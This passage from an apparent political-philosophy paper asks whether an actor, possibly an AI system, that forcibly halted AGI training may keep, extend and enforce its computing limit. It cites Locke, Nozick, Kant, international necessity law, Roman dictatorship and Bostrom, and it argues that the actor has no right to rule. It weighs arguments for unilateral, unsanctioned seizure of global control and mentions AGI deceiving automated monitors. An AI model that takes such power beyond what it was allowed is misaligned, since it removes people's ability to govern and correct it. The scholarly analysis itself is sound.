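The actor may stop the laboratory from restarting its machines, because the conditions for defensive force that applied to the original halt apply again and the facts are nearly the same. It need not have announced anything beforehand, and anyone else able to stop the laboratory may also do so. But the permission lasts only as long as the danger. The actor may keep the machines off while the laboratory's staff are trying to restart them, but a fine for last month's attempt would not be defence, because that attempt no longer endangers anyone.

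The weather institute threatens nobody. It might later switch its cluster to training AGI, but that possibility alone doesn't entitle the actor to act against it, just as customers may not confiscate a butcher's knives because he could attack them. The actor has a stronger case if the switch would take a day and the actor would need a week to respond, since waiting might then lose the last chance to prevent a disaster. Even so, defence permits only the least harmful precaution that would work, which might be watching the cluster from outside. To require the institute to apply for a licence, admit inspectors or stay below a certain size, the actor needs a rule that the institute has a duty to follow.

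The researcher is further from causing any harm, because somebody else would have to read her paper, decide to build AGI and succeed. If the paper gave complete instructions that anyone could follow immediately, stopping its publication might count as defence. An ordinary paper, like hundreds of others, only makes the next attempt slightly easier, and is not itself an attack that somebody could repel. A ban on publishing such work might be wise, but it would have to be a general rule rather than an act of defence.

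There are good reasons for somebody to make rules, but they do not show that the actor may do so. If the actor relies on separate defensive acts, it has to find every dangerous project in time, and it may not survive its first failure. Companies would also like to know in advance what will get their machines switched off.

### Locke's right to punish

The actor might reply that it is only punishing people who break a moral law that already binds them, not making rules. John Locke (1689), in *Of the State of Nature*, argued that where people have no common government, everyone may punish breaches of natural law, the moral law that forbids harming others in their life, health, liberty or possessions. Otherwise, he thought, the law would be useless, because nobody could enforce it. He gave the example of a prince who punishes a foreigner for a crime committed in the prince's country. The foreigner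 has never accepted that country's laws, so the prince has no more power over him than any person naturally has over another. If the prince may still punish him, then people may sometimes punish others without having authority over them.

This is what the actor needs. Locke also held that the rulers of independent states are in a state of nature with one another, so his theory suits enforcement across borders better than enforcement within them. If the actor and the laboratory are both Californian companies, they already have a government that punishes crimes, and Locke thought that people who join a political society give it their right to punish.

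If Locke is right, the actor could punish the laboratory, since recklessly risking everyone's life is surely a breach of natural law. It could not punish the weather institute or the researcher, who have harmed nobody. They have broken only the actor's own rules, and the right to punish breaches of natural law does not include a right to add new rules to it.

Even against the laboratory, the actor would share the right to punish with everyone else. People in a state of nature are equals, so Locke held that if one person may punish an offender, "every one may do so". The laboratory's competitors and forty governments could each fine it too, and none of them would have the authority to decide that it had paid enough. They could also punish the actor if it destroyed the weather institute's cluster by mistake, since it would have damaged innocent people's possessions, and Locke says that whoever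 judges wrongly is answerable to the rest of mankind.

Locke treats compensation as a separate right that only injured people have, so a magistrate may pardon a thief but may not waive what the thief owes his victim. Companies whose harmless runs the actor halted would therefore keep their claims to compensation, even if the actor declared that the emergency excused it from paying.

Locke admitted that people judge their own cases badly, and recommended government as the remedy. But he considered absolute monarchy worse than the state of nature, because the monarch judges his own case and nobody may question him. An actor that kept all enforcement for itself and answered to nobody would be in the monarch's position.

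In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick tried to show how one enforcer could exclude the others without everyone's consent. He imagined people in a state of nature hiring private protection agencies, one of which comes to dominate. He thought that people have procedural rights against unreliable ways of deciding who is guilty. The dominant agency may therefore stop outsiders from using risky methods on its clients, as long as it compensates the outsiders for what they lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* point out that this could include shutting down a rival enforcer that is reliable but has not sufficiently proved it. Nozick never considered how much compensation such a rival should receive.

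The actor could similarly argue that forty amateur enforcers would be dangerous, so it should stop the other thirty-nine. However, Simmons explains that Nozick's agency gets its special position from its clients. People collectively hold the right to punish, and the agency has the largest share because more people have entrusted their shares to it than to anyone else. The actor has no clients, so a joint agency set up by a dozen governments with their citizens' consent would have a much larger share. The actor's methods are also as unproven as its rivals', so if unproven methods justify stopping an enforcer, the others could stop the actor.

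Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, thinks the argument fails even for an agency with clients. She thinks the compensation either adds nothing to the argument or supports it only in a way that conflicts with Nozick's own commitment to voluntary political relations. She suggests that Nozick's followers should drop the natural right to punish, because it is incompatible with procedural rights. They could then say that only a state can enforce people's rights without wronging anyone. If she is right, the actor might still defend people against the laboratory, but it could not fine the laboratory afterwards.

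### Whose limit?

It is also hard to work out from morality alone what the fine should be. Locke says that a punishment should be severe enough to make the crime "an ill bargain to the offender". Suppose resuming the run is worth $10 billion to the laboratory if nobody detects it, and nothing if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, then a fine of *F* makes the crime a bad bargain when

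*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × $10 billion.

The fine must exceed $10 billion if the laboratory has an even chance of getting caught, and $40 billion if the chance is one in five. Two conscientious judges with different estimates of that chance would therefore impose very different fines. Locke was sure that natural law had its own measures of punishment, but he said that describing them was beside his purpose.

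Locke blamed most of the trouble in a state of nature on ignorance, bias and unequal power. Kant argued that even well-meaning people need a common law, partly because they lack assurance about one another. *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein, 2009) explains that they also need one because general principles do not settle every particular case. Two neighbours may agree about how people acquire land and still, in good faith, disagree about where the boundary between their fields lies. Neither has to give way, because neither one's judgement is a law for the other, so they need a judge who decides on behalf of everyone. On this view, the highest court has the last word because it has public authorization to decide, even though it can make mistakes.

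Varden (2011), in *Coercion and the State*, notes that philosophers who read Kant in this way find two kinds of indeterminacy, one in specifying principles and one in applying them. A halt would have both. Somebody has to specify how much computation is too much, how inspections will work and what the penalties are. Somebody then has to apply the limit, for example by deciding whether a new model's total includes the computation that went into an older model it builds on. The argument against the actor is then:

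1. Morality forbids reckless AGI projects, but it does not fix a computing limit, an inspection procedure or a penalty.
2. Several limits, procedures and penalties would be reasonable.
3. Nobody has a duty to accept a private party's choice among reasonable options just because that party has made it.
4. Whoever makes one option binding on everyone else is therefore making law, which takes a moral power.
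5. A permission to stop dangerous projects does not include that power.

Suppose the actor forbids any training run that uses more than 10²⁵ operations. A group of medical institutes proposes a limit of 10²⁶ instead, with independent inspectors at every run above 10²⁵. Existing laws use both figures as thresholds, though neither law forbids training above them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶. The actor's limit leaves more room for error, while the institutes' limit allows more useful science but depends on the inspectors.

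A consortium now wants to train a harmless protein model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is allowed under the institutes' limit but not under the actor's. The institutes and the actor agree that reckless projects are wrong, so that principle cannot explain why the consortium should follow the actor's limit.

The actor might say that its limit binds because it is correct, no matter who proposed it. *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law* (Koltonski, 2021) discusses an objection of this kind from the philosopher David Enoch. If I act on my belief that a bridge is unsafe, my reason is that the bridge is unsafe, not that I believe it is, so I am not claiming any special authority for myself.

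Koltonski replies with an analogy to games such as baseball. Honest players can disagree about whether a runner is out, but the game needs one answer for everyone. A player who carries on as if her own call settled the question has taken over the umpire's job, even if she only meant to follow the rules. Koltonski argues that people who disagree responsibly about justice are in a similar position. Waldron (2009), in *Kant's positivism*, describes a community divided over whether parents may disinherit a surviving child. The executor can divide the estate only once, so the community needs one rule even if both views are sincere.

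Enoch's objection is persuasive in the case of the laboratory. The actor stops the laboratory because its AGI would kill people, and doing so doesn't require claiming authority to settle disputes for others. Kant, as Ripstein reads him, agrees that defending yourself against attack needs no public authorization. But nothing about AGI makes a training-compute limit of 10²⁵ operations correct and 10²⁶ incorrect. Even if a single best limit exists, nobody can show what it is.

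Superior expertise would not turn the actor's preference into law either. In *Farewell to Political Obligation*, Zhu imagines a group of law professors who write a set of rules that is more just than the state's. Their rules are still not law, and the professors may not enforce them. It is easier to deny this authority to the professors than to the actor, because the professors live in a state that already has laws, whereas no world government has set a limit on computation. But the absence of a lawmaker doesn't give anyone the authority to act as one.

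The actor could try claiming only a liberty to use force, and no right to be obeyed. This would not be enough, as Zhu's own theory shows. He thinks that people in a legitimate state have no duty to obey its laws, and may even resist enforcement. But the state still needs a moral power, he thinks, because people ordinarily have a claim not to be coerced, and the state removes that claim by issuing a law. The laboratory lost its claim by endangering everybody, but the consortium has endangered nobody, so it keeps its claim unless somebody with the power to make law removes it.

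The actor would also set the limit, look for offenders and decide who was guilty. Kant thought a lawful state must keep these jobs apart. Ripstein's explanation is that if rules can change in response to a particular case, there is only force and no law. For example, the actor might lower its limit after hearing of a project it disliked.

### Any limit is better than none

A defender of the actor can concede all this about the two numbers and still argue that companies should keep to 10²⁵, because the world needs some limit soon, everybody has heard of this one, and a long argument about a better one would leave the world without any. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place. Many chose Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to think of it too, although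 it was not an especially good place to meet. Options that stand out in this way are called salient.

A computing limit is slightly different, because a company that stays below the lower number obeys both limits. Companies need a common limit because they are racing, so each will hold back only if it expects the others to. Suppose two companies prefer different limits, but the halt will collapse unless they keep to the same one. Their payoffs might look like this, with the first company's payoff given first:

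| | Second company keeps to 10²⁵ | Second company keeps to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps to 10²⁵ | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First company keeps to 10²⁶ | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The second company would prefer the higher limit. But once the actor's announcement has led both companies to expect 10²⁵, the second would lose two points by switching alone, so it has a reason to follow the actor's number. It may also have a moral duty to do so. If exceeding the limit would restart a race that could kill people, the duty not to endanger others requires the company to keep to the limit that everyone else is following.

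This reply does give the companies a reason to follow the number, but it doesn't show that the actor has a right to set it. If a newspaper had guessed at a safe limit and all the companies had settled on it, they would have had the same reason to follow it, yet nobody would think the newspaper had the power to make law. The same distinction matters if the actor now lowers the limit to 10²⁴. If the actor had a moral power to set the limit, its announcement would change the companies' duties. But if they have reason to follow a number only because it is salient, nothing changes until they expect one another to follow the new one, and as long as the others keep to the old limit, each company should too.

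Kant, as Ripstein reads him, would concede even less to the reply. He thinks a convention can benefit everyone and still not bind a particular person, because others may not force you into an arrangement just because you would gain from it. This seems too strict for a company whose defection would endanger others. But the protein consortium could fairly give this answer. If it trains its model openly, before inspectors everyone trusts, and the run alarms nobody, it has not weakened the halt, and salience gives it no reason to wait.

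Finnis's argument from effectiveness would give the actor a stronger claim to authority than salience does, but only while companies followed the actor's directions. If a coalition of governments announced a limit of 10²⁶ and the companies began keeping to it, the argument would support the coalition's authority instead.

Salience is also a much weaker reason to accept the actor's penalties than to accept its limits. Companies need to expect the same limit, but the halt does not depend on the laboratory paying its fine to the actor in particular. Even if the actor's figure of $10 billion were the only one anybody had heard of, the laboratory would have no duty to pay it.

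### If machines do the enforcing

The actor could build a system that monitors every large data centre and automatically switches off any run that passes 10²⁵ operations. No official would give orders, and nobody would pay a fine. The system would treat everyone alike and give a single answer in every case, which might seem to solve the problem of indeterminacy.

But the neighbours in Ripstein's example need an answer from someone entitled to give it, not just a single answer, which a coin toss could also provide. A system that applies the actor's limit perfectly is still carrying out the actor's choice. If the system also chose the limit, it would be making law, and Lazar's doubts about whether an AI system could have authority would apply.

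In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the owners of an empty farmhouse had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door, and it badly injured the leg of a man who had broken in to look for old bottles. The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld an award of damages against the owners, reasoning that they could not use a device to do what they had no right to do in person. The same principle applies to switching off a computer, though that is far less harmful than firing a shotgun. If the actor would wrong the consortium by stopping its protein run in person, it would also wrong the consortium by building a machine to do it.

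Automation matters more if the system assesses each run for danger instead of applying a fixed limit. Each halt would then be a separate defensive act, carried out very quickly, and its justification would depend on the system's accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 large runs a year, two of them dangerous, and the system stops 99 per cent of dangerous runs and 2 per cent of harmless ones. In an average year it would stop about two dangerous runs and 20 harmless ones, so about 9 per cent of the runs it stopped would be dangerous.

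If the danger is that everyone will die, a 9 per cent chance easily justifies a pause while somebody checks, but it comes nowhere near justifying a penalty, or keeping the machines off once the check has found nothing. The weather institute could fairly insist on a prompt check by someone other than the actor, and on compensation for the lost time.

A fast and accurate system would also weaken the case for any standing rule. The actor wanted to limit cluster size partly because it might not respond in time if somebody misused a cluster. If it could stop a dangerous run within seconds, it could leave the weather institute alone unless such a run began there. But this would work only if the system could detect the danger, and an AGI that could deceive its own makers might deceive the system too.

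## May the actor sustain the halt for years, or extend it?

A year after the halt, the large machines are still off. The rival project that was weeks from finishing has broken up, and nobody else is close to building an AGI. The actor wants to keep its limit anyway, because it expects somebody to get close again within a year or two if the limit is lifted. The emergency that justified the original act is over, so the actor now has to justify the limit by the likelihood of another one.

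### When necessity runs out

International law has rules for states in a similar position. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies international law, set them out in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). They are not a treaty, but international courts often apply them. Under Article 25, a state that has broken an international obligation may plead necessity only if it meets four conditions:

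- Its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- The act did not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation does not itself exclude the plea.
- The state did not contribute to the emergency.

In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil before more of it reached the coast. The Commission's commentary gives this as an example of necessity. The plea would have covered burning that oil, but not boarding and inspecting other Liberian tankers, although any of them might have run aground next.

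Under Article 27, a successful plea does not cancel the obligation. The state must comply with it again "if and to the extent that" the emergency has ended, so the duty can return in stages. In the running case, the actor halted every large run because it could not tell which one was the rival's. Once it knows that the protein researchers' run is harmless, it should let them resume, even if other runs are still dangerous. Article 27 also leaves open whether the state owes compensation for the losses it caused.

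The International Court of Justice applied this reasoning in 1997, after Hungary had abandoned its share of a dam project on the Danube and pleaded that the dams threatened the environment. The court found the danger too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with it. It added that necessity could not have ended the treaty in any case, because Hungary's duties would have revived once the emergency was over. The court also said, in the actor's favour, that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is no less certain and inevitable for being distant. If somebody will certainly rebuild an uncontrollable AGI unless the halt continues, a date five years away might not defeat the plea. But the actor would have to show that this was certain, and most people who fear AGI claim only that it is likely.

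These rules apply to states, so a company or an AI system could not use them. No plea can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule that no state may depart from, such as the ban on aggression. A state that invaded its rival to halt training therefore could not rely on necessity. The rules are still a useful model for the moral question because they distinguish the end of a danger from the passing of time.

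Suppose a man sees that his neighbour's garden wall is about to fall onto a footpath. She is abroad, so he props it up with a beam from her shed. He may leave the beam there for a week or a year, as long as the wall would fall without it. When she comes home and offers to rebuild the wall, he has to let her. The wall is still as dangerous as it was on the first day, but his beam is no longer the only way to protect people on the path.

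The actor's position also changes once governments have had time to act. No government could have acted in the weeks before the rival finished, but in two years a government can pass a law and train inspectors. If governments are able and willing to take over, the actor's control is no longer necessary, however dangerous AGI remains. If they are unwilling, the actor may still stop particular projects that threaten people, as anyone may. Similarly, if a man's neighbour comes home and wants to pull the beam out without mending the wall, he may stop her from dropping the wall on somebody, but he doesn't gain authority over her garden.

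### Emergency power with a date

A power that lasts as long as the danger has an obvious weakness, because the person who holds it usually decides whether the danger is over. The Roman Republic dealt with this by limiting its dictators to six months in office. In an emergency a consul, normally on the Senate's advice, named a dictator for a particular task. Most fought a war, though some only held an election or hammered a ritual nail into a temple wall. Custom required the dictator to resign early if he finished early. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a surrounded army, and resigned on his sixteenth day as dictator.

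Machiavelli thought the dictatorship did Rome only good as long as the city appointed dictators through public procedures. He noted in his *Discourses on Livy* that a dictator could decide alone how to respond to a danger, but could not take away the Senate's powers or replace old institutions with new ones. The harm came from men who gave themselves power. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC after winning a civil war, with no fixed term and the task of writing laws and settling the state. He later resigned voluntarily. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and after his murder the Romans abolished the office.

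The actor in the running case looks more like Sulla than Cincinnatus, since it has no term and nobody gave it a task. It could set itself a six-month term, but if the halt then simply lapsed, the race would start again. The consuls and the Senate stayed in office while a Roman dictator served, so somebody was always there to take over from him. A fixed term is safe only if another body is ready to continue the work or decide that it should end.

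*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, and includes something like the Roman device. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours such a halt. Under their draft, the head of a technical body may tighten the limit on computation immediately if delay would be a security risk. That official cannot prolong the emergency change, which lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

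A self-appointed actor has no council overseeing it, but it could ask governments every six months whether the halt should continue. Asking would matter only if the actor was prepared to end the halt if they said no.

### Why the limit has to fall

Holding a limit steady for five years would already be hard to justify without authority. In practice the actor would probably have to keep lowering it, because developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a limit that starts at 10²⁵ operations must after *t* years be

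10²⁵ ÷ *r*ᵗ.

If *r* is 3, the limit must fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in five years, to about 4 × 10²². If *r* is 6, it must fall by a factor of 7,776, to about 1.3 × 10²¹. Both figures assume that 10²⁵ was only just safe at the start. If the actor had left a tenfold margin, an *r* of 3 would use it up in about two years.

Nobody knows what *r* is. Scher and colleagues use 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly 3 or 4, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a range of 2 to 6. Other estimates are much higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports a median of about 10 from one method, but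 the individual results run from 2 to 400 and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests 60, which would mean that the computation needed halves every two months.

The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and because researchers have to measure capability with tests that soon become too easy. Some calculations also falsely assume that every laboratory's methods are equally good at any given time. The estimates do not all measure the same thing either, since Epoch AI's guess includes training done after a model's main training run.

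These differences compound over several years. Over five years, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 32 at the low end of Epoch AI's range and by a factor of more than 300 million at the high end. The table shows what some of the estimates would mean for the owner of sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week, so they would need 20 years to reach the actor's original limit.

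| Yearly fall in computation needed | Where the figure comes from | Limit after five years | Time for sixteen H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Invented, to show slower progress under a halt | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 4 × 10²² | 30 days |
| 6 times | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 23 hours |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁰ | Less than two hours |
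| 60 times | MIRI's high estimate | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | Less than a second |

The last row is hard to believe, which suggests that such a rate could not continue for five years. But even at a factor of three a year, a limit that at first affected only the largest companies would eventually affect a university department with a good grant.

The halt might slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement came from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A ban on training larger models would keep developers from getting the larger gains. Smaller models would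 also benefit less from what developers already know, so the actor could lower its limit more slowly than the formula implies.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI also notes that models improved during the past year without much growth in training computation, probably because developers used better data. People could keep improving data during a halt. A limit might also speed up the search for efficient methods, since they would be the only lawful way to build a better model. The invented rate of 1.5 in the table is therefore possible, but an actor could not count on it.

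Sustaining the halt would gradually turn into extending it. In the first year, the actor might deal with a few dozen companies, all of which knew they were doing something that people considered dangerous. Later it would have to watch hospitals, universities and eventually private individuals who had nothing to do with the original emergency. Each time it lowered the limit, it would forbid something it had previously allowed, and it would have to decide when the evidence required this and how much margin to leave. The actor already lacked the authority to choose between limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and it would now be making a similar choice every year for a growing number of people.

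### Smaller computers

Most of the people affected would be harmless, but the danger could still justify lowering the limit to some extent. If tests showed that a run of 10²⁴ operations could now produce the same uncontrollable AGI that once took 10²⁵, a company about to start such a run would threaten people just as much as the original rival did. The actor could stop that company without claiming any new right, but it could not on this basis forbid every run of that size just because a few might be dangerous.

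The dangerous ones would also become harder to find. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. If efficiency kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually matter. Although they want a halt that may last for decades, they concede that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor home computers, and that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable.

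Under Article 25, even a real peril does not excuse an act that seriously harms other parties' essential interests. Switching off thirty data centres costs their owners money, but searching millions of homes would take away much of the privacy that people need to live freely. Extinction would take away more, so the searches might be permissible if they were the only way to prevent it. But the actor would have to show that no lesser measure would work, including a limit on the research that makes small computers dangerous.

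Small computers would matter from the start if the rival in the running case had finished its AGI, or had come close enough that somebody could complete it with little further computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), another MIRI paper, explains that training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas running it may take only a few, so the actor could not prevent the AGI's use by watching large data centres. Nor could it confirm that the rival had deleted every copy, since the files of the largest openly released models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An early halt would therefore be much easier to sustain than a late one, although there is better evidence of danger later.

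### Research

Limiting research would affect fewer people than searching homes. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems, and propose monitoring them through interviews and whistleblower protections. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but think a halt would fail without them. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery like that could make the actor's limit useless before anyone noticed. Barnett also thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

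The original danger gives somebody a reason to restrict this research, but restricting it would usually require a general rule, which the actor has no right to make.

A ban on research could also prolong the danger meant to justify it. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the halt might end once researchers had built a record over several years of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some of that work requires experiments on capable models. If the actor forbids those experiments, the emergency may never end, leaving the actor in charge. The actor would then also fail the last condition of Article 25, because it would be contributing to the emergency it invokes. The ban would also silence the scientists best placed to check whether the actor was right about the danger.

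The actor could reduce this problem by publishing its evidence and letting others decide which research to allow. But then it would be handing over the most important decision in the arrangement.

### Other dangerous technologies

An actor that can monitor computers everywhere could use the same system to look for people designing a deadly virus. The danger of AGI does not justify that search, because permission to prevent one catastrophe is not a general permission to prevent catastrophes by governing. If somebody is about to release a virus, the actor may stop them for the same reason anyone may, but this would be a new emergency with its own evidence.

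Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best case for extending control in this way. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Once the method got out, a tiny number of murderous people could have destroyed city after city, and the threat of punishment would not have stopped them all.

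Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He says that states currently cannot reliably stop every small group from doing something terrible, and that nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. His remedies are strong global governance and preventive policing, which might involve everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. He calculates that monitoring at about $140 per person a year would cost less than one per cent of the world's output.

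Two steps in his argument are especially useful to the actor. He argues that such a system would take years to build, so waiting for a black ball to appear might be fatal. He also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, the system need not come about by fully legitimate means. It would be enough if one superpower became dominant and could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. Applied to the running case, the argument is:

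1. Some future technology will probably devastate civilization unless somebody can police the whole world.
2. Nobody could build the means to do so in time after the technology appeared.
3. The actor already has much of what it would take.
4. Therefore the actor should keep its powers and extend them to other dangerous technologies.

Bostrom does not draw this conclusion. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of such a system would outweigh its harms. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end if a bad ideology ever took hold in a world government. He also intends the policing for acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, and no such majority supports the actor's limit on training.

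*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the hypothesis itself, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we don't have to assume technological development will continue. The first objection is weak if the weapon is easy enough to make, because even one person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. The second is stronger, and the running case supports it. If the actor has halted one technology for years, then people can sometimes choose not to develop an area of technology, and they may not need to police everybody to be safe from its dangers.

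Even if the hypothesis is true, it would be a good reason for somebody to have these powers, but not for this actor in particular. This justification also has no natural end. The beam can come down when the neighbour mends her wall, but there will always be another invention that might turn out to be a black ball. If the actor may rule for as long as a black ball is possible, it may rule forever, which the conditions on necessity are meant to prevent.

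### What if the halt is useless without years of rule?

So far the argument has allowed the actor to stop AGI but not to govern afterwards. A critic can say that this is no real position, because the two cannot come apart:

1. Unless somebody sustains the halt for years, it only postpones the catastrophe, at enormous cost.
2. An act that imposes enormous costs and only postpones the catastrophe is not justified.
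3. Sustaining the halt means making and enforcing rules for more and more people, which requires a right to rule.
4. The actor has no right to rule.
5. Therefore the actor was not justified in halting AGI in the first place.

Anyone who still thinks the halt was right seems to have to give up the fourth premise and say that the actor does have a right to rule. The objection is serious, because most defenders of pivotal acts want a lasting result. There are three ways to answer it.

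**The act was never justified.** This answer follows from accepting the whole argument. It is correct for an actor that halts the world's training runs with no idea of what should happen next. But even a temporary delay can be valuable. Suppose a man builds an earth bank to keep a flood out of a village, knowing that it will burst in a week because he can't maintain it alone. In that week the villagers can leave or build a better bank. Similarly, if the rival's AGI would have killed everyone this month, a halt that lasts only a year gives eight billion people another year of life and gives governments a year to act. The second premise is therefore false in at least some cases. It is more plausible when the danger is less certain, because the delay is then worth less but does just as much harm.

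A justified halt does not necessarily give the actor authority to rule, even if only rule can sustain it. The argument for such authority assumes that a person who may pursue an end may also take the necessary means. Something like this principle is often true. A woman who pulls a small child out of a river may also feed him and keep him warm, since the rescue would otherwise be pointless. But she does not become his parent, and she has to hand him over when his aunt arrives.

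Permission to halt AGI also puts nobody else under a duty to obey the actor, so at most it could permit the actor to use further force. An indispensable actor might have the surgeon's narrow authority, but it would have it because other people needed its directions, not because it had been right to halt AGI.

The view would also reward an actor for destroying the governments' own monitoring systems during the halt, because the damage would give the actor years of authority.

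**The act was justified only if a legitimate body was likely enough to take over.** On this view, the actor's permission to impose the halt is separate from any right to rule, and although the halt needs years of rule, the actor doesn't have to provide it. Whether the halt was right therefore depends partly on what the actor could reasonably expect others to do.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a similar problem in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he accepts the invitation, he will never get round to writing the review. They thought he should decline. Other philosophers reply that he should accept and write it, since he is able to, and that his laziness is no excuse. The actor's case is easier, because the work that might not get done is mainly other people's. Both sides can agree that when success depends on what others will freely do,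 you have to estimate how likely they are to do it.

### How good a chance?

Some invented values show how such an estimate would work. Suppose the halt is worth 10 if a legitimate body sustains it and 2 if nobody does, because even a short delay has some value. Suppose it costs 5 either way, counting the money and work that people lose and the benefits that AGI would have brought. If *p* is the chance that a legitimate body takes over, the halt is worth more than it costs when

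10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 5,

which simplifies to 8*p* > 3. The chance must therefore exceed 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. At 25 per cent the halt would be worth 4, which is less than its cost. At 50 per cent it would be worth 6.

The relevant chance is the one that remains after the actor has intervened. If it was 50 per cent beforehand, an actor that worked in secret and left governments frightened and humiliated might have reduced it to 20 per cent, while one that published its evidence at once and offered to give up control might have kept it at 50. The calculation therefore affects how the actor should behave as well as whether it should act.

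The required chance of a legitimate successor also depends on the actor's other options. If warning governments and waiting would be worth 2 on balance, the halt has to be worth more than 2 rather than just break even, and the required chance rises to 5/8. The required chance falls if the actor can do some good without a successor. For example, if it could go on stopping dangerous projects one at a time, as anyone may, and this raised the value of the halt without a legitimate successor from 2 to 4, a chance of more than 1/6 would be enough. But this fallback is worth less each year, because stopping projects one at a time gets harder as smaller computers become dangerous.

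The sum leaves out the possibility that the actor never gives up power. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a legitimate body takes over, a 30 per cent chance that the halt lapses, and a 20 per cent chance that the actor rules permanently and badly, an outcome worth −20. The halt is then worth 5 + 0.6 − 4, or 1.6, which is less than the loss of 5 it involves. It is therefore not worthwhile, even though the chance of a legitimate successor is well above 3/8.

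The assigned values are the weakest part of this calculation. Someone who thinks a sustained halt would save humanity may object that it is worth far more than twice the losses it causes. If it were worth 10,000, with the other figures unchanged, a chance of about 3 in 10,000 would be enough, and requiring a likely successor would rule out almost nothing. The same difficulty arose in weighing a small chance of extinction against financial loss.

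Above all, the sum omits rights. It adds up gains and losses without asking who bears them, as if the protein researchers' lost work belonged to the actor. Most people think you may not take what belongs to someone else merely because doing so makes the total slightly higher. Suppose we required the gains to be at least one and a half times the losses before anyone could impose those losses on people who had not agreed to them. The chance of a legitimate successor would then have to be at least 11/16, or about 69 per cent. If we required the gains to be at least twice the losses, a legitimate successor would have to be certain. I don't know of any principled way to choose the multiple, and compensating those who lost most would lower it.

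The sum also doesn't account for who rules. A halt the actor sustained alone for thirty years, competently but without anyone's consent, would prevent AGI just as well as one sustained by a legitimate body, so it would also be worth 10. Anyone who thinks the difference matters has to appeal to something other than the value of preventing AGI, namely the claim of the people under the halt not to have a stranger decide for them what they may build.

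## What do other people owe an actor who was justified but has no authority?

Suppose that the morning after the halt, the actor announces that nobody may restart the rival's project. The rival's engineers have a duty to leave the project alone, and if they do, they will have done what the actor told them to do, but they may not have obeyed the actor. Similarly, if a stranger shouts at you not to push someone down the stairs and you don't push, you have hardly obeyed the stranger, because you already had a duty not to push.

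Complying means doing what someone says, and obeying means doing it because they said it. A right to rule is a right to obedience, so the actor could get nearly everything it wants from other people without authority over them, if they have other reasons to comply.

### Complying without obeying

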